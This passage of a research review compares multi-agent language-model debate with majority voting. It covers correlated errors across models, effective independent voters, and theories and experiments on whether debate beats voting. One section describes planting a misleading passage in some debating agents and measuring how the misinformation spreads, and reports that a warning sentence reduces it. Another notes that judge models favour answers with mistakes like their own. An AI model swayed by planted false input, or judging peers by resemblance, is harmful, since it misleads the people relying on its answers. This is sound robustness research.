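This approach then corrects for chance as before. A simpler approach is to measure how often two models gave the same answer on the questions they both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts the cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, so its measure also reflects how often they are wrong together.

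### Overlap between different models

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice exam answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by the company Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
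| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so students also share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. When both partners in Singh's pairs were wrong, they had chosen the same option 41% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Correcting for chance as above gives 0.21 for Singh's students, 0.34 for the Hugging Face models and 0.40 for the Helm models. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the models seem to share wrong answers considerably more than classmates do.

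Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only modestly. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy and other features. On Helm, the difference was 2 points. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

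More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even across companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. As a model improves, such questions make up a growing share of its apparent errors.

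Newer results also show that errors overlap a lot between models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that had to pick the better of two responses, so judges that were wrong about the same pair had made the same choice. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open one. That low figure may partly reflect different error rates, since the errors of a model that often fails can't correlate strongly with those of a model that rarely does.

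In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because an unexpected outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

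A model added as a judge may not provide an independent check. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy.

### How often every model is wrong

Correlations between the errors of pairs of models do not determine how often every model in a group gets the same question wrong. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions and each gets two wrong. Here are two ways their errors could be distributed.

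| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both groups, any two models are wrong together on exactly one question, so every pair has an error correlation of zero. But only the first group has a question that every model gets wrong. Researchers therefore have to measure directly how often all the models are wrong on the same question.

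Chen did this with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% |
| Graduate-level science, free response | not all 67 | 79 | 12.7% |

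The mathematics rate was more than twice what the correlations between pairs predicted, but it is based on 17 problems, some of which may have been graded incorrectly. The best model scored 83.6%, which is low for current models on this set, and Chen had already replaced an earlier grader that misread long answers. The programming rate is based on only five problems.

The two science rows show how much the format matters. Chen asked 79 questions in both formats. With answer options, at least one model got each question right, but without them, all the models got the same ten wrong. Lucky guesses must explain part of the difference, because when dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one is very likely to guess right.

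When every model answers a question wrong, a vote can't produce the correct answer, and neither can an oracle that always picks a correct answer if there is one, because both can only select among the models' answers. Discussion can produce it only through co-construction, where the models work out an answer that none of them gave at first.

### A physics test the models had not seen

Tests that have been online for years are a poor guide to shared misunderstandings, since models may have memorised the answers. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) used a new 21-question test on relative motion that had not yet appeared online. Each question was given 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year university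 students. GPT-5.2 got its 73% with reasoning mode off, and scored 85–86% with it on.

All three chatbots made mistakes on four of the questions. The table shows the most common wrong answer to each and the share of all responses that chose it.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | C (7%) | C (40%) | C (100%) | B (9%) |
| 10 | A (7%) | A (23%) | A (17%) | A (12%) |
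| 16 | D (27%) | D (43%) | A (70%) | C (24%) |
| 20 | B (3%) | B (87%) | B (47%) | A (42%) |

On three of the four questions, the chatbots shared the same most common wrong answer, though Gemini 3 Flash gave it only once or twice per question. The students' most common wrong answer matched the chatbots' on only one question. Each chatbot's errors also tended to fall on one option, while the students' errors were more spread out.

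Question 4 shows how such an error can arise. A drone flies at right angles to a moving boat, and the question is how fast the drone appears to move when seen from the boat. It appears to move faster than its own speed, whatever the two speeds are, because the boat's motion adds a sideways component. About 85% of students got this right. GPT-5.2 misread the perspective in the drawing and took the drone to be flying partly along the boat's direction. It applied the physics correctly to this misreading and concluded that the answer depended on the speeds. Gemini 3 Pro misread the drawing in the same way in many of its responses.

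If GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had answered question 4 as a pair, both would have been wrong about 60% of the time, with the same wrong answer in two-thirds of those cases. The chatbots did not discuss the questions, but more reasoning did not help GPT-5.2 much on questions 4 and 16. On another question, where GPT-5.2's mistake was in the physics, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 60% to 100%. A model is unlikely to correct an answer by reconsidering it if it misreads the drawing again.

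Tufino and colleagues suggest that the models misread the images because current image encoding captures the gist of a scene better than its exact geometry. If so, models from different companies could share this weakness even when they are equally good at the relevant physics.

### Medical questions with models and people

In *Knowledge Is More Than Performance*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) examined how the overlap between group members affects discussion. They compared pairs of models, trios of models, trios of medical students, and pairs of one student and one model. Each member answered multiple-choice medical questions alone, discussed them in writing with the rest of the group, and answered again.

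The model groups consisted of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They worked on 200 questions from four medical test sets and exchanged six messages per question. The students rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measured the models' confidence by asking each question five times with the options shuffled and calculating the share of identical answers.

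From these first answers, Sheffer and colleagues calculated what they call the diversity gain. This is how much more accurate the better partner could become by using only its own confidence to decide when to take the other partner's answer. For a pair, it amounts to

$$\text{diversity gain}=\sum_c s_c\,\max(0,\;w_c-b_c)$$

Here s_c is the share of questions on which the better partner has confidence level c, b_c is its accuracy on those questions, and w_c is the other partner's. If the better partner is more accurate at every confidence level, it should never switch, and the gain is zero. In a trio, the calculation uses the confidence of a member that disagrees with the other two.

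The table gives the diversity gain in percentage points, and accuracy before and after discussion.

| Group | Diversity gain | Best member | Average member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two models | 0.3 | 78.7% → 77.7% | 74.7% → 77.9% |
| Three models | 0.7 | 82.5% → 78.5% | 76.1% → 78.8% |
| Three students | 3.6 | 80.3% → 85.3% | 75.4% → 85.2% |
| One student, one model | 7.3 | 76.7% → 82.6% | 64.7% → 82.0% |

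In Sheffer and colleagues' groups made up only of models, discussion brought the members to about the same accuracy, raising the average but lowering the best member's score. Their statement that accuracy declined in these groups is therefore true only of the best member. In the pairs, the worse model rose from 70.6% to 78.0%, while the better one fell by a point. In the trios, the two weaker models gained 4.8 and 7.4 points, and the best lost 4.

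The student trios did better than their best member had done alone, and better than the 78.6% that a vote on their first answers would have scored. Another 30 students answered the questions twice without discussing them, and their scores rose by only 0.7 points. The best students in that control group fell from 83.3% to 82.1%. Selecting the highest scorers from the first round favours those who were lucky, which may also explain the one-point drop among the better models.

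There are several reasons not to read the table as a clean comparison between people and models:

- The student–model pairs used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than those in the model-only groups.
- The students chose which questions to discuss with GPT-4-Turbo, and the analysis covers only those 562 questions out of 1,600. They may well have chosen ones they were unsure about, where another opinion helps most.
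- The student trios answered questions with only two options, and the three kinds of group worked on different questions.
- The model groups had no reflection control.

The diversity gain also captures differences in what two partners know only if their confidence reflects those differences. Suppose one model is right on 80% of questions and another is right on half of the rest. Someone who always knew which to trust would score 90%. But if the better model were equally confident about every answer, its diversity gain would be zero, because its confidence would give no sign of when to switch. A figure of 0.3 could therefore mean that the models know the same things, as Sheffer and colleagues conclude, or that their confidence doesn't show where they differ.

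The figures for student trios are harder to interpret. Fully confident students who disagreed with the other two were right 87.5% of the time, and the other two were right 68.8% of the time. These figures cannot describe disagreements alone, because a lone dissenter on a two-option question is right exactly when the others are wrong, and the two figures would then add up to 100%.

GPT-4-Turbo started out more accurate than the student in 26 of the 30 pairs analysed, yet its accuracy in those pairs rose from 76.6% to 82.2%. A weaker partner may help if it is wrong on different questions, but without a control we can't tell how much of the gain came from the student.

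### One misinformed member or three

Researchers can create shared errors in a more controlled way by giving the same false input to as many group members as they choose. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some members of a group a short passage that supported a wrong answer, without telling them to deceive the others. Each group consisted of three copies of one model (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B) and answered questions about common sense, morality and facts.

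Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among three independent answers. The vote included as many answers written after reading the false passage as the debate did, so the comparison shows what discussion adds when the starting information is equally bad.

With one misinformed member, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. The other two members can outvote the misinformed one, but a debate gives it a chance to persuade them.

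Other members adopted the misinformed member's answer no more often than that of any other member who disagreed with them. But the misinformed member disagreed much more often, in 50–93% of comparisons with another member, compared with 7–39% for uninformed members. Speaking order also mattered when the last speaker's answer decided the outcome.

With two or three misinformed members, debate usually scored higher than voting without debate, by up to 24 points when the members voted at the end. The exception was Llama-3.3 on common-sense questions, where debate scored 7 points lower. But when all three members had read the false passage, debate scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single model that hadn't read it.

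These figures are close to the worst case, because the debates used only passages that two other models had judged misleading. But when only one member had read the passage, that member began with the intended wrong answer in only 30–64% of debates. A group with three misinformed members could therefore start with one or more right answers, so the gain over the vote does not measure how often groups recovered from an all-wrong start.

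A sentence warning the models that the extra information might be unreliable helped in most cases. When all three members had read the false passage and the group decided by a final vote, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points. It had no significant effect when the passage was true.

### Recovery from a wrong start

Groups of models can recover when every member starts out wrong, as in the arithmetic example from Du and colleagues. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes another case, in which three models checking facts initially agreed on a wrong answer. One changed its answer in the second round, and the group ended up right. That model might have changed its answer without any discussion.

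Some systems end a debate as soon as the models agree, which leaves no chance to correct an error they all share. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), about 27% of debates ended after one round. These debates reached the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer debates. Stopping early was therefore sensible on average, but it made the shared wrong answer final in the other 18% of one-round debates.

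Very few studies report how often a group of models reaches the right answer when every member starts with a wrong one. The closest figures mostly come from groups that may have included a member with the right answer.

| Study | Who started wrong | Share that ended right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) | Teams with a wrong joint answer | about 5% |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o's four peers | 6% |
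| *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* | Members of a wrong majority | 4–34% |
| Becker and colleagues | Misinformed members of groups of five | 10–36% |

In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, three different models had all answered the questions correctly before the researchers added a misleading sentence to the evidence. Half the teams then began with a right joint answer and half with a wrong one. Debate raised the error rate from 50.0% to 59.5%, and five times as many teams went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. From these overall results, we can estimate that about 5% of the wrong teams recovered and 24% of the right teams lost their answer. The models could answer these questions without the misleading sentence, so their errors did not come from a lack of knowledge.

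Becker and colleagues' range is for common-sense questions with two options, so any member that switches from a wrong answer is automatically right. Many of those members could also hear from peers that had not read the false passage, and most still didn't recover.

None of these rates comes with a matching rate for models that reflect without discussion. Reflection alone could account for much of the recovery, as it could for Singh's pairs. If each of three copies had a 10% chance of correcting itself, at least one would do so in 27% of groups if those chances were independent, but in only 10% if the copies always succeeded or failed together.

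Discussion could also prevent recoveries. A copy that finds the right answer on its own may go back to its old answer when two peers agree on a wrong one. It may also fail to persuade them, since Hao and colleagues found that one correct peer raised GPT-4o's chance of ending up right by only eight percentage points. On balance, discussion could therefore hurt a group that starts out all wrong.

Batra and colleagues come closest to measuring this net effect with their reflection control. After three rounds, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common with debate than with reflection, depending on the model. If debate had corrected many more groups that began all wrong than reflection did, that would have lowered the rate. But the rate also rises when an initially divided group settles on a wrong answer, so it does not show what happened to the groups that began all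 wrong. Finding out would require looking only at questions that all three copies initially got wrong, and comparing how many groups ended up right with debate and with reflection.

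## Why repeated rounds raise agreement more than accuracy

A majority vote can correct errors without any discussion, as long as the voters make different mistakes. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.343+0.441=0.784$$

The vote is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for each voter. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, their majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100%, but if they are each wrong more than half the time, it becomes less accurate.

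When a question has several options, the right answer only has to be more popular than any other. *Debate or Vote* gives a lower bound on the vote's accuracy in that case. With N voters, K options and a gap of Δ between the chance that a voter picks the right answer and the chance of its nearest rival, the vote is right with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^2}\qquad\text{if } N>K/\Delta^2$$

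Suppose each model picks the right one of four options 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. The bound guarantees 99% accuracy for a thousand models, but it applies only to groups of more than a hundred. Three models, with ties settled at random, would be right about 45% of the time. Most debates use three to ten models, so voting helps them much less than the theorem's limit suggests.

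The vote's advantage also depends on the voters making their errors independently. If the three 70% voters always gave the same answer, their vote would be right 70% of the time, like any one of them. If they gave the same answer on half the questions and answered independently on the rest, the vote would be right 74% of the time.

### How many voters a group is worth

Batra and colleagues express this loss as a number of effective independent voters. For a group of three,

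$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between members' correctness. To see where the formula comes from, score each voter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of three correlated voters' average score is 1 + 2ρ times that of three independent voters, and n_eff is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much.

| Correlation | Effective voters |
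| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 |

Chen's correlation between repeated answers from one model is 0.80, so three such answers would count as only about 1.15 independent answers. Three answers from different models of similar accuracy, which have a correlation of 0.42, would count as about 1.6.

The formula is only a rough guide to how well a majority will do. In the earlier example of two groups answering four questions, every pair of members had a correlation of zero, so the formula gives both groups three effective voters. Yet the majority was right on three of the four questions in the first group and on only one in the second. The number of effective voters also falls when some questions are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone, even without discussion. Any claim that debate destroys independence therefore needs a comparison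 with the same models working alone.

### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Two theories give opposite answers to whether debate should beat a vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li treat each copy of a language model as something like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The share of balls of a given colour is the copy's belief in that answer, and also the chance that it will give it. After each round, every copy adds one ball for each answer it has read, including its own. If *a* of a copy's *A* balls stand for the right answer, and *c* of the *n* answers it reads are right, its new belief in the right answer is

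$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{a+c}{A+n}$$

Suppose three copies each begin with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each copy reads three answers, each with a 60% chance of being right.

| Right answers read | Chance | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 21.6% | 69% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 54% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 46% |

The beliefs in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%, which is where the copies began. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one. Some debates strengthen the right answer and others weaken it, but the copies move together in both cases, so they become more likely to be right or wrong together without becoming more likely to be right. A vote on their first answers, by contrast, would be right 65% of the time.

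This result rests on two assumptions. The first is that each copy's belief equals the average belief of the members it reads, which is reasonable for copies of one model with the same prompt. This implies that a copy that gives the right answer has no better information than the others and is right by chance. The second is that each answer adds one ball, regardless of whether it is right or how good the reasons for it are.

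Choi, Zhu and Li tested five copies of each of two small models on seven tasks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The copies' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the paper's theory predicts. The table gives the group's accuracy, averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
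| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote beat debate using only five responses, while even the two-round debate used 15 (the researchers did not count the first answers as a round). For Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six tasks, both methods averaged about 73%. For Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points without arithmetic. Something other than neutral mixing must also have affected Qwen's arithmetic debates, since they left the group less accurate than one copy, which scored 81%. Cut-off responses may have contributed. When Batra and colleagues tried the same limit on response length with a newer Qwen model, 28% to 50% of its responses ended before reaching an answer.

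A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave similar results. On grade-school word problems, a single copy scored 75.7%, the vote scored 94.3%, and debate scored 94.0% at best.

The urn model explains the flat accuracy better than the rise in agreement. Under this model, copies with no prior belief would choose each answer in proportion to how often it appeared among the answers they had just read. After a two-to-one split, each copy would choose the majority answer two times in three, and all three would agree in only a third of cases. Real models agree much more often than that, so they must give the majority more than its proportional weight.

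### How debate could beat a vote

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that debate can improve on a vote. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) set out the assumptions of both theories side by side.

In Hu and colleagues' theory, a hidden concept θ governs each response. It is roughly a way of understanding the question. In Du and colleagues' gem problem, one concept would be that the number of rubies follows from the number of diamonds, and another that the number is unknown and has to be found by trial. A model that reads the others' responses z₁ to zₙ to question x weighs the concepts by Bayes' rule:

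$$P(\theta\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_n)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta)$$

Each response now counts according to how well it fits each concept, so responses can carry different weights. Suppose a model starts out 40% confident in the right concept and 60% in a wrong one. It reads one right solution that is six times as likely under the right concept, and two wrong solutions that are each twice as likely under the wrong one. The odds in favour of the right concept become

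$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{6}{2\times2}=1$$

The model is now 50% confident in the right concept, although two of the three solutions were against it. If the right solution had been only as convincing as each wrong one, the model's confidence would have fallen to 25%.

Hu and colleagues assume that once a model has settled on a concept, its next response does not depend further on the question or the discussion. They also assume that at least one member's first response fits the true concept better than it fits any other. Yoa and colleagues call such a response a correct seed. Having a seed in the group raises the expected accuracy of the next round. Under some further conditions, the debate's final answer is right more often than a vote on the first answers.

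The claim about the next round is fairly weak, because it only compares groups that have a right response with groups that don't. It could be true even if groups did worse than their own initial votes. To beat those votes, groups must also avoid losing right answers that the majority already had.

The multiplication in Bayes' rule also causes a problem when members are copies of one model. If the two wrong solutions in the example come from the same mistake, they are one piece of evidence, but the model counts them twice. This leaves it 50% confident in the right concept, when counting them once would leave it 67% confident. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of theory to explain why debate can strengthen a correct hypothesis when responses are diverse and entrench a shared misconception when they are correlated.

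### Which assumption separates them

Yoa and colleagues use symmetry to reconcile the theories. They argue that debate is neutral when all members are alike and all read one another, but can correct errors when one response is much more informative than the rest. Their account is right but incomplete, because differences between members are not enough by themselves for debate to correct errors. Under the urn model's counting rule, a weak member improves when it reads stronger ones, but a strong member gets worse when it reads weaker ones. *Debate or Vote* extends its proof to members with different beliefs and finds a measure of the whole group's belief that still has no tendency to rise.

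The theories differ mainly in whether a right answer persuades other models more than a wrong one does. In the urn model it never does, but in Hu and colleagues' theory it can, because a right solution may fit the problem better. Choi, Zhu and Li show how much this advantage could improve accuracy. In one variant of their debates, a copy that gave the right answer kept it for good, while copies with wrong answers could still change. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% in ordinary debate and 77% for the vote. This variant requires the answer key, so it can't be used in practice.

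In a group of three, such an advantage could matter when one member starts with the right answer and the other two agree on a wrong one. A vote is then certain to fail, but the member who is right could still persuade the other two. If two or three members start with the right answer, the vote is already right, so debate can only match it or do worse. If nobody does, there is no right answer to spread, and Hu and colleagues' result does not apply.

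The balance between these groups can be written as a sum. If the initial vote is right with probability v, debate overturns a share r of the wrong majorities in favour of the right answer, and it loses a share l of the right ones, then

$$\text{debate accuracy}-\text{vote accuracy}=(1-v)\,r-v\,l$$

When a majority vote is right 80% of the time, debate must correct wrong majorities at four times the rate at which it overturns right ones to match the vote's accuracy. In a study by Hao and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o adopted right answers in 33% of cases and gave them up in 24%, after adjustment. The first rate is only about 1.4 times the second, and if the ratio were no larger for whole groups, debate would be less accurate than the vote.

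### Three rounds and twelve

Batra and colleagues measured the combined effect on a group's answer. For each question, they took the majority answer among three copies at the start, after three further rounds of debate, and after three rounds of reflection. They excluded questions where any copy gave an unreadable answer. Including those questions would have raised debate's lead over the initial vote to about three points, mostly because unreadable answers were most common at the start and counted as wrong.

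| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, vote | 88.0% | 77.3% | – |
| Accuracy, debate | 89.2% | 77.8% | – |
| Gain over the vote, points | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity, reflection | 6.6% | 11.8% | – |
| Wrong unanimity, debate | 9.8% | 19.2% | – |
| Increase over reflection, points | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Llama's half-point gain could easily be due to chance. It also combines two opposite results, since debate raised Llama's accuracy on safety questions from 73.9% to 78.1% but lowered it on knowledge questions from 75.7% to 71.6%. The comparison with the vote favors debate, which used twelve responses while the vote used three. Compared with reflection, which used the same number of rounds, debate's gains for Qwen and Gemma were inconclusive. Llama did better with debate than with reflection, but partly because reflection lowered its accuracy.

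The main obstacle to higher accuracy was a wrong initial majority. In those cases, Qwen groups and Llama groups each became unanimous on the majority's wrong answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection alone. Debate can therefore have corrected at most 24% of Qwen's wrong majorities. Only 12% of Qwen's initial majorities were wrong, so correcting them could have raised its accuracy by no more than about three percentage points.

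Groups that began with a two-to-one split became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often through debate as through reflection. When they did, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the group ended right or wrong, so how many members initially held an answer seems to have mattered more than whether it was right.

The debates on 600 questions went on for twelve rounds. The next table covers only questions on which the copies initially disagreed. Its figures are ranges across the three models.

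| After twelve rounds | Debate | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups that were unanimous | 94–99% | 35–37% |
| Groups that were unanimously wrong | 40–57% | 9–21% |
| Effective independent voters | 1.02–1.07 | 1.70–2.10 |

The figures for wrong unanimity are imprecise because they come from only about 45 groups per model. Choosing questions on which the copies disagreed makes them look unusually independent at the start, but this affects both columns. After twelve rounds, asking three debating copies was hardly more useful than asking one.

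Most of the convergence happened early. In 90% of Qwen's debates, 88% of Gemma's and 70% of Llama's, no copy changed its answer after the first exchange. Between the sixth and eleventh exchanges, the copies wrote around eight million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), but the results moved by about half a point.

Unanimous wrong answers become more common partly because unanimous answers of every kind do, so their increase overstates how much less reliable an agreed answer has become. Over all 600 questions, copies of Qwen agreed 99.3% of the time after twelve rounds of debate and 83.6% of the time after reflecting alone. Among only the questions with a reference answer, they agreed on a wrong answer 13.7% of the time after debate and 8.8% after reflection. Roughly 14% of the agreements were therefore wrong after debate, compared with 11% after reflection.

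That difference is modest, and the bigger loss is that disagreement almost disappeared. Copies that reflected alone still disagreed on about one question in six, so a user could see which answers to check. Copies that debated disagreed on fewer than one in a hundred, although more than one in ten of their answers were wrong.

### Agreement in words only

Models can also write that they agree or disagree without changing their answers. Qian had committees of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions with no correct answer, and instructed the model at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Some committees used several models from the GPT-5.6 family, and others mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

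The instruction greatly changed how much agreement the models reported, but their answers hardly changed. They reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of friendly replies and 10–19% of hostile ones. In every kind of committee, a member's last choice matched its first in 92–97% of comparisons. In the two-member debates, members changed their choice in 4–5% of turns.

Members did often change their choice when they replied with strong agreement to a partner who had mildly disagreed with them. They changed it every time in committees drawn from one model or one family, and 55% of the time in mixed committees. When they replied to mild disagreement with mild disagreement, they changed it at most 3% of the time.

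These models seem much less likely to change their answers than the small ones Batra and colleagues studied. Both open models gave almost all their probability to the option they already held, and a partner's objection moved it by three percentage points or less. The questions may explain part of the difference, because they asked for opinions, which involve no calculation to check for errors. Members that began with the same opinion also had little reason to change. Still, newer models may be harder to talk out of an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

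### The same computation spent on voting

Debate uses many tokens because each model reads the others' responses as well as writing its own, so a fair comparison has to count tokens as well as responses. Using two commercial models, Yoa and colleagues compared a single answer, a vote among seven answers, and a debate in which three copies of a model exchanged responses for two rounds and then voted. The table gives accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and the average number of tokens per problem.

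| Model and task | One answer | Vote | Debate | Tokens, vote | Tokens, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, competition problems | 80.0% | 86.4% | 74.8% | 5,200 | 11,800 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest competition problems | 55.7% | 56.7% | 56.0% | 7,400 | 20,300 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, altered word problems | 88.4% | 91.2% | 88.6% | 2,600 | 5,600 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, competition problems | 73.0% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 7,300 | 16,100 |
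| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest competition problems | 79.8% | 84.7% | 86.4% | 11,700 | 29,100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, altered word problems | 94.4% | 94.8% | 93.2% | 2,400 | 5,900 |

The vote scored higher than debate in four of the six comparisons and tied in one, using less than half the tokens in all six. Debate won only on the hardest problems with GPT-4.1-mini, by 1.7 points. Oddly, GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on the general set, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between rows.

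Earlier audits reached similar conclusions. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) surveys them and reports that debate often fails to beat simpler ways of combining answers. Qian adds that some equal-budget comparisons favour debate at one budget and repeated sampling at another.

Du and colleagues' original result, in which debate beat a vote by a few points, is therefore not typical of later work. The result may still be correct, because debate's lead over a vote depends on the model and the task.

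### Tasks on which debate wins

Chen and colleagues found one of the better cases for debate when they asked models to detect mistakes in GPT-4's responses. They scored the models by F2, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of flags that were correct, giving more weight to mistakes caught. In ten runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone and Llama-3.1-70B scored 77.3. When the two debated under the collaborative rules that Chen and colleagues recommend, they scored 83.5 or 83.1, depending on which one also acted as judge.

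The extra computation doesn't explain this lead. With the same number of tokens, about 14,700 per response, the debate beat 14 repeated answers from either model. A vote across both models levelled off at around 82, even with 28 calls.

F2 does favor methods that flag responses readily. If 60% of the responses contained a mistake, a detector that flagged every response would score 88. The debate with GPT-4o-mini as judge still had a small advantage on F1, which weights precision and recall equally. It scored 76.3 in a single run, compared with 74.3 for a vote and 74.9 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

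The result of debate also depended on the partner model. Mistral-Small scored 62.4 alone, and its debate with GPT-4o-mini scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. Under Du and colleagues' rules, the same pair scored 76.9.

The advantage disappeared on grade-school word problems. With 16 calls to small models, the collaborative debate scored 90.6%, Du and colleagues' version 87.8%, and repeated answers from Qwen2.5-7B alone 90.8%. On 30 much harder competition problems, the collaborative debate solved six and repeated answers from Qwen solved four. With eight calls, the debate solved three and Qwen again solved four, so these problems provide little evidence for either method.

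Some studies that report large gains from debate did not compare it with a matched vote. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) found that in 19 of 21 settings, models scored higher after one exchange with another model than they had alone, and their accuracy rose by about 7% on average. Some of the models gained more from reflecting on their own answers than from debate, so the exchange itself may account for less of the improvement than these figures suggest.

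*Debate or Vote* found another small advantage for debate in medicine. When the five copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% and a vote scored 82.4%. Different roles did not help debate on word problems, where it scored 80.3% and the vote scored 93.7%.

Batra and colleagues' largest gain over the vote was 15 points, for Qwen on harder questions from academic subjects. That is hard to reconcile with the gain of about one point on knowledge questions as a whole, and part of it may come from the unreadable first answers.

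In the better cases, including the logic puzzles described earlier, one member can often show another something checkable, such as an overlooked mistake or a step in a calculation. This fits Hu and colleagues' theory, in which debate does better when right responses carry more weight, and Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for "truth wins". When an answer depends on a fact that some members don't know, or when all members have about the same chance of being right, voting takes less computation and is usually at least as good.

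None of these equal-computation comparisons used models near the late-2026 frontier. The strongest commercial models in them, such as GPT-4.1-mini, date from 2025. Qian's committees used newer models, but their opinion questions cannot show whether debate makes GPT-5.6 more accurate. Stronger models might be better at recognising a correct argument, but they also start with fewer wrong majorities to overturn, so debate has less room to improve their accuracy.

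### Why long debates end wrong more often

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) covers 7,300 attempts at questions in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. Groups that agreed in the first round were right 82% of the time, while groups that needed more rounds were right only 46% of the time. This difference does not by itself show that the extra rounds lowered accuracy.

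But in these experiments, the models answered independently in the first round. Groups that agreed in round one had not discussed anything, so their 82% accuracy is the accuracy of a unanimous vote. Every other group had at least one member who disagreed, which usually means the question is hard.

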